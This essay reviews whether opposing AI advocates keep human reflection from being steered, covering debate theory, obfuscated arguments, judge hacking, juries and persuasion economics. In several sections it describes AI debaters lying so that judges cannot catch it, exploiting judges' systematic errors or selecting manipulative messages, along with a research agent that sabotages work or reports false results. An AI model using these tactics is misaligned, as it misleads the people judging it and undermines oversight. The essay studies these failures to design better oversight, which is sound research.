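# Opposing AI Advocates and Human Reflection: Does Hearing Rival Systems Make People Harder to Steer?

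## What opposing AI advocates are meant to do for reflection

Opposing AI advocates are AI systems that argue for different answers to the same question in front of a person who has to choose between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the arrangement in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It might also protect people who think through factual, political and moral questions with an AI assistant. Whoever shapes such an assistant can influence what its users conclude, and a rival system arguing the other way might weaken that influence.

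Suppose a voter, Nora, spends several evenings in the month before a referendum on assisted dying discussing it with one AI assistant. She asks what safeguards other countries have, raises the pressure that disabled people might face, and describes her father's last weeks. The assistant is polite and well informed, and it leans slightly towards legalisation. It answers each of her fears with a safeguard but doesn't question her hopes. She votes yes, can explain why, and would say the view is her own. Had the assistant been just as polite and well informed but leaned slightly the other way, she might well have voted no and felt just as sure that she had made up her own mind.

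Suppose the voter also uses a second assistant, from another company, that leans towards no. When the first tells her that two doctors must confirm a patient's consent, the second asks how a doctor would detect pressure from a family. She can put each assistant's best point to the other. She may still vote yes, but she will have heard the case against it from a system that does not play it down.

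Nora's thinking over that month is reflection, which means working through a question before settling on a belief or value she is prepared to stand by. Endorsement is her considered acceptance of the result. Steering means changing the conclusion a person reaches through reflection, using a push that would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. The single assistant steered Nora if the same gentle push could have led her to say no.

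### Why endorsement is weak evidence

An obvious check is to ask Nora whether she stands by her view. The trouble is that the assistant had a hand in forming the person who answers. The problem is easy to see in the formal definition of endorsement in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for aligning AI with preferences that change during use:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$$

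Here τ is the course of events the person went through, and θ_T is her preferences at the end, time T. The score is high when those final preferences favor how things went. But an adviser that leads Nora to say yes, and to approve of how she got there, scores exactly as well as one that leads her to say no and to approve of how she got there.

There is evidence that people miss this kind of influence. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which opinionated writing assistance changed the views people expressed in their text and then their attitudes, and users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary help. Users' trust in a system and liking for it are no better as guides to its influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, argues for measuring influence directly, for instance by recording a person's judgement before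 and after the advice. Researchers who rely on users' impressions could reject a system that protects people's decisions and accept one that people like and follow too readily.

Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic does not obviously help either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's conduct in a personal matter as reasonable and justified. According to the title, labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

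Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, raises the same difficulty for a personal AI adviser meant to help someone live by her own values. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, but then it will treat real growth as a lapse. It can instead "chase the horizon" and follow whatever values she holds now, but then it may endorse changes that it caused. Lang calls this choice the Anchoring Problem.

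Lang would keep the single adviser but have it challenge the user. It should press her on gaps between her stated values and her conduct, and not go along with a radical change of course without a radical justification. This would probably have helped Nora a little. But Lang grants that the adviser's ability to handle the problem depends on choices its developers made beforehand, and a user with only one adviser has no easy way to notice if they chose badly.

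### Debate, consultancy and model pluralism

An advocate is any AI system that argues for one side, whether someone assigned it that side or it leans that way. Researchers have mostly studied opposing advocates through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate debate with two AI systems arguing over where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side answers that expedited service takes only two weeks, the Alaska side has no reply, and Bali wins. The traveller could judge the debate without already knowing how long passports take, because she only had to follow the exchange to its last step.

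Irving and Askell connect this game to reflection. By a person's values they mean, roughly, whatever makes her choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Their ideal is reflective equilibrium, which they describe as the answer she would give if someone had helped her past her biases and she had all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as she wanted. Debate is supposed to approximate that answer within an ordinary person's time and patience. They admit it is unclear whether the ideal is well defined for actual people.

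Irving and Askell also expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who drops a bias once someone exposes it should become less biased, while one who enjoys having her bias confirmed will pick the debater who confirms it. Their intuition is that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it.

To test whether a second AI advocate helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) set up the standard version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge questions one expert, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer and gets twice the space per round so that the judge has as much to read as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of the usual way of training assistants, in which a system learns to produce answers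 that people rate highly. If raters cannot tell true answers from plausible ones, that training rewards answers for being plausible, whether or not they are true.

Consultancy is therefore a harsh comparison, since nobody makes an everyday assistant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not improve after a consultancy, but the consultant was as likely to be misleading as not. The result leaves open how debate would compare with an assistant that is usually right and only occasionally biased. The harsh comparison is useful for studying steering, though, because the question there is what happens when someone directs the adviser toward a wrong answer.

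Nora's second evening is an example of model pluralism rather than debate or consultancy. Model pluralism means that a person has access to several AI systems made by different developers, with no assigned sides. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for both debate and model pluralism as supports for reflective equilibrium. It argues that debate between systems allows something like the back-and-forth of reflective equilibrium, and that a world with many different AI systems, watching one another and cooperating with people, would be better able to sustain that process.

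But the two designs have different weaknesses. A debate guarantees disagreement, though Carro and colleagues had to require their debaters to keep to a consistent line, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. However, a single company may run the whole debate, choosing both advocates, the order in which they speak and the question. Under model pluralism, no company controls every model, but the models may not disagree, and Nora has to look for the disagreement herself.

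### Three meanings of "untainted"

People who hope that opposing advocates will keep reflection "untainted" can mean three different things by the word. They may mean that the person reaches the truth (the truth test), that she reaches the same conclusion whoever tries to steer her (the steering test), or that she would accept the process if someone described it to her in full (the disclosure test).

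Suppose a company builds an assistant to answer questions about a food additive that is harmless. The assistant tells users so, and persuades them by flattering them and leaving out awkward studies. Of every 100 users, 95 end up with the right answer, so the procedure does very well on the truth test. If the company had believed the additive was harmful, the same flattery would have led about 95 of them to the wrong answer, so the procedure fails the steering test badly. Many users would presumably be annoyed to learn how the assistant persuaded them, so it also fails the disclosure test.

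A coin toss, by contrast, passes the steering test perfectly because nobody's lean affects a fair coin, but it finds the truth only half the time. Someone who refuses to listen to any argument also passes, so low steering is worth having only if the person still responds to reasons.

The disclosure test and the steering test can also give different results. Lang mentions Father Justin, a Catholic chatbot that offers faith advice. A Catholic who consults it about a moral question wants Catholic guidance. She passes the disclosure test, since a full description of the system would only confirm her choice, but fails the steering test, since a chatbot built on another creed might have led her to a different answer. It is not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Steering matters most when people do not know that they have chosen a side by choosing an adviser.

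The disclosure test is hard to run because people asked afterwards have already been influenced, which is also why their endorsement is weak evidence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) partly avoids this problem. In its experiment, an AI helped participants choose a book, and some of the books were sponsored. Participants then decided whether to keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. A change of mind is evidence that the first choice depended on not knowing. No change is harder to interpret, since a person may keep a book because she likes it or because the sales pitch still influences her. Describing the process to people beforehand would give clearer evidence, but it would also make them more guarded.

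Nora's question has no answer key, so the truth test can't be used. Most questions on which people would mind having been steered are at least partly like hers, and for those the steering test has to be the main one.

### The steering effect

The steering test has a number attached to it. Offer people a choice between positions A and B, push some of them towards A and others towards B, and compare the shares who choose A:

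$$\text{steering effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(A \mid \text{push towards } A) - P(A \mid \text{push towards } B)\Big]$$

If 70% choose A when the push favours A and 50% choose A when it favours B, the steering effect is half the difference, or 10 percentage points. An effect of zero means the direction of the push makes no difference, and an effect of 50 points means everyone chooses the option it favours.

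Half the difference is the average distance that a push moves people, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what they would have chosen without one. If 62% would have chosen A if left alone, the push towards A moved people 8 points and the push towards B moved them 12, which averages to 10. Any other starting figure gives the same average, because it cancels out.

The steering effect is also separate from accuracy. If A is the right answer, average accuracy over the two pushes is half the sum of the two shares, while the steering effect is half their difference. Shares of 90% and 70% give 80% accuracy and a steering effect of 10 points. Shares of 100% and 60% give the same accuracy but twice the steering effect. If a judge believes every consultant, her shares are 100% and 0%, so her accuracy is 50% and her steering effect is 50 points, the maximum.

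The formula comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which estimates the two shares from a statistical model of the judges' choices. The researchers had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories and gave one side a rhetorical device, such as heavy jargon or extra length. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the device from the effect of the truth. They found a steering effect of 8.6 points, and they doubt that showing users competing arguments would necessarily make persuasion less of a risk. Because all the participants read debates, the study shows that two advocates do not remove steering, but not whether they leave less of it than one.

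In that comparison, a single assistant's push is the side it takes. With two advocates, both sides are always present, so the push has to be some advantage for one of them, such as a stronger model, more space or the first word. A fair comparison would give whoever is trying to steer people the same resources in both cases and measure how much they succeed.

The measure also has limitations. It counts a push that contains a good argument as steering, even if people were right to respond to it. People who move toward the position being pushed and people who move away from it offset each other in the total. The measure misses any bias that both advocates share, such as treating A and B as the only options worth discussing.

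### Mill and Christiano

The hope behind opposing advocates is much older than AI. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that a person holds a view on good grounds only if she has heard its opponents. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He makes an exception for geometry, where all the argument is on one side. In morals, religion and politics, most of the case for any opinion consists of dispelling whatever seems to favour its rivals. Someone who cannot answer the other side's reasons, or doesn't know them, has no ground for preferring either opinion. Mill thinks she should rationally suspend judgement, but that people instead follow an authority or their own inclination, much as Nora did during her month with one assistant.

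Mill thinks people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and who "do their very utmost for them". Hearing the arguments from their own teacher, along with the teacher's replies, isn't enough. By this standard, one assistant that dutifully lists pros and cons falls short, and a debater with an assigned side is second best. Mill does allow for second best, saying that where an important truth has no opponents, we should invent them and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find.

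Mill also attaches two conditions that AI versions of his argument tend to leave out. First, the opposing opinions must be defended with "equal talent and energy", or one will outweigh the other. Second, the benefit goes to calmer and more disinterested bystanders. Open discussion does not cure partisans, who often reject a truth more violently because an opponent said it. Mill would therefore not expect the same benefit for someone who brings a settled loyalty to a debate between two assistants.

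Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has the opposite worry. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* he separates two things that people do at once. Deliberation is working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements, and it makes us into the people we want to be. Competition is making money, fighting wars, running campaigns and buying advertisements to persuade people. It makes us into people who can win, and it spreads whichever ideas are best at spreading. He expects AI to greatly speed up competition, so he would like AI systems to compete on people's behalf while the people deliberate at their own pace, shielded from the results.

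Persuasion is a difficult case for this plan, as Christiano says himself. People need to talk to one another to deliberate well, but any conversation is also a chance to filter information, mislead people and play on their fears. Once each side fears manipulation by the other, each has a reason to race to become smarter first. He suggests that people might deliberate apart for a long time before coming back together, or agree early on to rule out some kinds of manipulation. He does not claim that either approach fully solves the problem.

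Wei Dai, replying under the post, asks whether competition may have kept deliberation sound so far. He suggests that good habits of reasoning spread largely because the societies that had them won, and that without this pressure the habits could drift like fashions in clothes. Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guesses that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% to harder ones. Neither has much data, and both say the problem is neglected. Christiano concedes that competition is currently a useful check on deliberation and says he finds the prospect of losing it scary.

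Christiano also helped to propose AI debate, which is compatible with his later worry. Debate was a way of getting good answers out of AI systems under rules designed for that purpose, while his worry is about contests over people's values with no such rules. He and Mill disagree about what advocates do when they try harder. Mill expects greater effort on both sides to bring out more of the reasons, while Christiano fears that the effort will go into whatever wins, which is only partly good reasons. If Mill is right, a second advocate should shrink the steering effect, and it should stay small as both advocates become more persuasive. If Christiano's fear is justified, each gain in persuasive skill lets whichever side is ahead steer people more.

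## Theory of debate: when the honest side should win

Mill expected harder argument on both sides to bring out more of the reasons, and AI research has a similar, formal idea. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems in which honesty should be the winning strategy if one assumption about human judges holds. Later theorists have mostly studied what goes wrong when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge makes mistakes.

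### The game and its central claim

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks whoever said the most useful true thing. Because the game is zero-sum (one side gains exactly what the other loses), neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. Developers would train the systems on a very large number of these games, adjusting them towards whatever wins, much as the program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing itself.

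Once training is over, the debates can stop. A user who asks a question gets Alice's opening answer, which should be honest because Alice kept losing in training with openings that Bob could refute. The proposal is therefore mainly a way to train one trustworthy adviser. The makers of Nora's two assistants need not have trained either of them this way, and the theory gives no guarantee to someone who listens to two ordinary products arguing.

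Irving and colleagues rest their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say this is an empirical matter and could be true in some settings and false in others. If it holds, they expect training to settle at a point where both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a system that lied would keep losing to an opponent that exposed the lie.

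A short debate can settle a large question because it follows a single line of argument. A full comparison of Alaska and Bali as holiday destinations would cover beaches, prices and the weather in February, but in the example debate the debaters argued about the passport instead. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, since Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether an opening move is good, but she can count the score after two experts have played the game out. The score is evidence about the opening because the loser would have taken any better line available.

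The rules differ from a courtroom's in two ways. Nobody has to defend a wrong answer, and Alice and Bob may even give the same one. A debater also wins by exposing a single misleading point, however good the opponent's other points are. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find this second rule unnatural, and that someone who has heard one moving argument and one false one may still believe the moving one.

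### What a limited judge can settle

To show how much debate could add, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that reads a statement and outputs true or false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This limits what H can compute, while the debaters have unlimited computing power.

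Working alone, H can answer only the questions it can solve itself. Computer scientists call that class P. With one adviser, H can also settle questions where a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check even if it was hard to find, like a completed sudoku. That class is NP. Adding an opponent and letting the two alternate takes H much further. Alice now wins if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

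In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ for the question q such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until H accepts her case. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

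Counting primes shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. She must also say how many lie below 500,000, and she truthfully says 41,538. Her total then implies 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob disputes that half, and Alice has to split it the same way. After about twenty rounds, they are down to one number that Alice counts as prime and Bob doesn't. The judge can catch the false total by checking the arithmetic and testing that one number, instead of all million.

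Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The results show that a weak judge doesn't in principle limit what debate can settle, but they leave open whether people are good enough judges and whether developers can train systems to play anywhere near optimally.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the prime-counting game because he knows which half contains the lie. A debater with unlimited computing power would always know this, but a real one may not. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem that had come up in experiments, where a dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that the opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it.

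Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers that could be the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these ten claims is false. To identify it, Bob would have to find the factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently, and a widely used form of encryption is secure only for that reason. So Bob guesses. If the debate goes through six rounds of splitting, his chance of picking the false claim in every round is one in a million. Otherwise the judge checks a true statement and rules for Alice.

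One way around this is to give up the narrowing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that the debater with the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even with limited computing time. The drawback is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For software, that would mean documentation that already answers every plausible criticism.

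*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps narrowing the debate to one subclaim at a time but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns a reward if his probabilities are inconsistent with those he gave in the previous round and she called the direction correctly. A human judges who was closer only in the last round.

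Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. That fits his belief that the number isn't prime, and he doesn't need to find the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so nine times out of ten she contests a range where Bob is only 10 points off. If she splits that range into ten more, he is only about one point off. Her rewards stay tiny, and she has already lost the opening round, in which Bob gave her original claim a low probability.

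Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using not much more computing power. An honest prover wins too, but only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose someone claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, so a 1% doubt about every step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Bob can defeat such a proof by doubting every step slightly, even if the proof is correct. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones. The first version of the theorem's proof contained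 an error in the definition of stability. Three additional authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected theorem.

Bob's computing effort also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a particular debate can still go wrong. For someone trying to think a question through, the main drawback is that Bob no longer argues. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the missing exchange of argument and counterargument among their protocol's shortcomings. Nora would see the first assistant's claims with a probability beside each, which might well be useful to her, but she wouldn't hear from an opponent doing his "very utmost" in Mill's sense.

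### What a safety case would have to assume

The theory covers only one part of what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving set out the rest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company whose AI research agent might sabotage the company's work, for instance by reporting false results.

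The case requires that training has made the agent good at the debate game, that an agent good at the game is mostly honest, that the agent does not become much less honest once deployed, and that the deployment setting can tolerate some errors. The theorems address only the second requirement, and they hold only if the judge's final answers are right. Buhl and her co-authors conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

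Of these assumptions, the tolerance for errors applies least well to Nora. A laboratory can repeat an experiment if an agent misreports one result in fifty, but a voter cannot repeat a referendum. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally to alignment safety cases. Engineers in safety-critical industries build a safety case over a system's whole life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to construct one after development to justify deployment.

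### Recognising a manipulative message

The theorems deal with false statements, but an adviser can also steer someone with true ones. Irving and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a very capable Alice finds words that make the judge do something dangerous. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so they would keep statements short and count on Bob to point out the attempt before it succeeds. But if a message works on the judge like an exploit on software, and she stops weighing what comes after it, no reply from Bob can help.

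Christiano has given a reason to expect Bob to notice in time. In an exchange with Wei Dai about how a person's own AI could protect her from persuasion written by someone else's AI, he argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts a hundred messages and sends the one it predicts will mislead her most. An equally capable defending AI will make much the same prediction when it sees that message, and can warn her.

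Dai's counterexample is a conversation that looks entirely normal. The attacker's system discusses philosophy, or what one ought to do, with someone and picks each remark to move her towards a conclusion chosen in advance. The remarks may contain a philosophical mistake that neither she nor her own AI can identify, because nobody has a reliable account of which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

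Christiano accepts that his argument gets fuzzier when one can't tell manipulation from deliberation, though he thinks the basic point survives. In Dai's case, the defender can see that a remark favours the conclusion but can't see the drafts the attacker threw away, so it can't tell from one remark whether the attacker selected it for its effect or it is simply a good reason. After several remarks, the defender may notice that the errors keep favouring the same conclusion. Christiano thinks the difficulty remains only where the right conclusion depends on things other people know but the person and her AI do not.

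That last condition seems to me less reassuring than it sounds, because much of moral and political discussion is learning from other people.

For a month, the first assistant answered each of Nora's fears with a safeguard. The second assistant sees only what Nora passes on, so it may not see all of these replies. If it did, it could notice that every one pushed towards yes, but an honest adviser's replies would mostly do the same if yes were the better answer.

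The argument also assumes that the debaters are equally able. Irving and colleagues say that a debater who is too strong may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute. In training, developers can match the debaters by using the same model for both sides. When a user compares products from two companies, nobody matches the models in this way.

### Judge hacking and juries

Bob can lose even to an equally skilled opponent if the judge is wrong about the small claim on which the debate ends. This happened in the only experiment in *AI safety via debate*. Two programs looked at a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing six pixels in all to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else and had to choose between the two digits. Shown six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time.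 It was right 88.9% of the time after debates in which the liar had to commit to its false digit beforehand, but only 74.4% without that commitment, because the liar could change its story to suit the pixels.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered fairly randomly over the digits. After debate, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Debate made the judge more accurate overall, but the liar still won some debates by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

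Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show in a 2026 paper, as Carro and colleagues report it, that systematic errors in a judge could let dishonest debaters win. They call this failure judge hacking. Narrowing a debate to one small claim makes it worse, because the debaters choose which claim the judge will decide. Even if a judge gets 99% of small claims right, a dishonest debater needs only a line of argument that ends in the other 1%. Voudouris and his co-authors therefore consider it crucial that a judge be reliable on the worst claims a debater could bring her to, not only on average.

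Designers can block some of these lines of argument by restricting what a debater may say. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, an AI judge marking answers to math questions is told to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, since the debater might cite a result that doesn't exist.

Voudouris and his co-authors also suggest juries. If jurors make different mistakes, a debater who exploits one juror's weakness may fail with the rest. Take seven jurors who vote independently and are each right 60% of the time. The probability that at least four of them are right is

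$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{7-k} \approx 0.71$$

so the majority does better than any one juror. But suppose the question touches a prejudice that all seven share, and each is right only 40% of the time. The same sum with the two figures exchanged gives 29%. The jury is now worse than a single juror, and a larger jury would be worse still.

Majority voting can also amplify steering, because it cancels errors that differ between jurors but strengthens a push that reaches all of them. Suppose 60% of jurors choose A when the push favours A and 40% choose it when the push favours B. Seven-person juries would choose A 71% of the time under the first push and 29% under the second. The steering effect is therefore 10 points on an individual and 21 points on the verdict.

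Jurors can also err together on particular questions without sharing a general prejudice. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much the vote varies by chance. For K judges with error rate ε, and an average correlation c between their errors, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[1+(K-1)c]$$

When judges' errors are uncorrelated (c = 0), averaging seven judges cuts the variance to a seventh of a single judge's. With a correlation of c = 0.5, seven judges cut it only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and with c = 1 they are no better than one. In that study, the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single model, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes.

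Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI judges, instructing some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all three judges on a panel were copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned the right answer in 25.8% of discussions, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to it in only 17.7%. On mixed panels the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so discussion favoured the truth. The mixed panels varied both the underlying models and their assigned personas, so either could be responsible. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Human juries did better when the researchers weighted votes by confidence, which helps only if people are more confident when they are right.

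### Questions of value

These guarantees all concern claims that are true or false, and only parts of Nora's question are like that. Whether two doctors can detect pressure from a family is a matter of evidence, and a debate could narrow it to what a particular survey found. But if the debaters agreed that families had pressured one applicant in a hundred, Nora would still have to decide whether that is too many, given what the other ninety-nine would suffer under a ban. There may be no checkable fact, like the passport date, that could settle that question.

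One could save the theorem on paper by letting H stand for Nora's own verdicts, so that the right answer is whatever follows from her verdicts on the small questions. But H is a fixed program that gives the same output for the same debate and doesn't change between debates. Irving and colleagues kept their image classifier fixed too, and warned that training the judge along with the debaters would make a particularly bad test. A person's values can shift while she listens, so an advocate can win by changing the standard she judges by. If H is whatever she thinks at the end, her final answer is correct by definition, which is the same defect as asking Nora whether she endorses her view.

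Debate also has a problem with weighing considerations against each other. In a debate about evidence, one side can summarise how the evidence adds up and the other can challenge any item. Irving and colleagues say this works when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not otherwise. People have not agreed on how to combine, for example, a dying man's pain with a disabled woman's fear of pressure.

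The 2018 design allows for questions that a debate can't settle. The judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too unlike to rank, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of one that the traveller can weigh against those of the other. In Nora's debate, an honest Alice could say that the facts are settled and the answer now depends on how much weight Nora gives to each risk. This would leave the decision to Nora, which might be the best result debate can offer on such a question. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance always wins, and judges would need some way to tell a real clash of values from a debater's attempt to avoid losing.

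Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt it on complex moral questions, because people may hold on to mistaken moral sentiments. They proposed choosing a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased, and measuring how that bias changes as debates get longer. Carro and colleagues left such questions out of their experiments. They write that without an answer key, a change in judges' beliefs would not show that the judges had improved, so researchers would need other measures, such as bias and fairness. The steering effect is one such measure.

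## Theory of competing advisers: when rival interests inform the user

A debater's goal is to have the judge declare it the winner. The company behind an ordinary assistant usually has a different goal, which may be to get users to buy a drug or vote yes, and it may not care whether they credit its own assistant or a rival's for the decision. Nobody assigns these advisers a side to argue, but their interests can still conflict. Economists have studied what a person can learn from such advisers since at least the 1980s, and computer scientists have recently applied that work to AI.

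### Steering a judge who reasons perfectly

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that an adviser can steer someone who reasons without mistakes. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the just verdict, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and what to ask witnesses, but the law requires him to report the results truthfully and in full.

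If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge knows that half of these 60 are innocent, but even odds are enough for her, so she convicts them all. She also knows exactly how and why the prosecutor chose the investigation.

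She also gains nothing from the investigation. She is right about 70 defendants, the 30 who are guilty and the 40 she acquits, but she would also have been right about 70 by acquitting everyone. If the defence controlled the investigation, it would investigate nothing, and she would convict nobody. The conviction rate is 60% with one adviser and 0% with the other, so the steering effect is 30 points, although nobody lied and she reasoned correctly. An investigation that always uncovers the truth has no steering effect, because she convicts the same 30% whoever runs it.

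Kamenica and Gentzkow find that an adviser can gain in this way whenever the person would not already do what the adviser wants and a slight change in her beliefs would not change her decision. For example, an adviser who wants a yes vote can gain when the voter leans towards no and is not on the verge of switching.

The prosecutor must commit to an investigation before he knows how it will turn out. An AI company does something similar when it releases a model, since the model's fixed habits then determine what it mentions and omits in every conversation.

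### What a rival adds

Suppose the defence can commission tests too. Of the 60 incriminated defendants, 30 are guilty. If the defence proves just one of them guilty beyond doubt, 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty. Guilt is now slightly less likely than innocence, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor can then clear two of the innocent ones, which leaves 29 guilty out of 57, and the judge convicts them all. As long as a group mixes guilty and innocent people, the judge treats them all alike and whichever side dislikes her verdict gains by sorting them, so the contest ends only when she knows the truth about everyone.

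The same two economists studied how far this generalises. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) compares competition with collusion, in which the advisers decide together what to reveal. It finds that the effect of competition is "ambiguous in general". Rivals are certain to reveal at least as much as colluders, whatever the advisers' preferences, only if each can add any further information to what the others have revealed. Such an adviser can tell the user more but can't take back what a rival has told her, so she will learn more if any adviser wants her to.

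The two lawyers met this condition because each could run a further test on exactly the people the other had left in doubt. Two AI products that don't see each other's conversations probably don't meet it, since neither can tailor what it adds to what the other left out. Even when the condition holds, rivals who all want the same thing may reveal very little, because they would also reveal very little if they colluded.

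In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) consider advisers who provide information that the user can verify. Competition between advisers may be unnecessary if the user thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the advisers want, because she can then treat silence as bad news. For example, if a shrewd buyer knows that a used-car dealer has a car's service history but won't show it, she assumes the worst. The dealer therefore has reason to show any history that is better than the worst.

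A buyer who has never heard of service histories draws no such conclusion. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to inform such a buyer either, since every dealer may prefer to keep quiet. The exception is when advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because an omission that helps one adviser then hurts the other, who will point it out whether or not the buyer knew to ask.

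Competition between advisers could help Nora, whose two assistants lean opposite ways on the vote, learn any fact that favours one side. But opposed advisers can still share some interests. If two travel assistants earn commission from rival airlines, one may well tell her about the other airline's baggage fees, but neither will mention that she could take the train.

### Models whose biases cancel out

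Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a precise condition for when rival interests are opposed in a useful way. They consider a user who can consult several AI models, none of which wants quite what she wants. The condition is that some weighted average of the models' goals comes close to her own:

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

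Here a is the user's action, y is the true state of the world, and u_A is how good the result is for her on a scale from 0 to 1. U_i is how good it is for model i or its maker. The weights w_i are nonnegative and add up to one, c is any constant, and ε is the remaining error. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull. If three models' goals were points on a page, the hull would be the triangle with those points as corners, and the user's goal would have to lie inside or near it.

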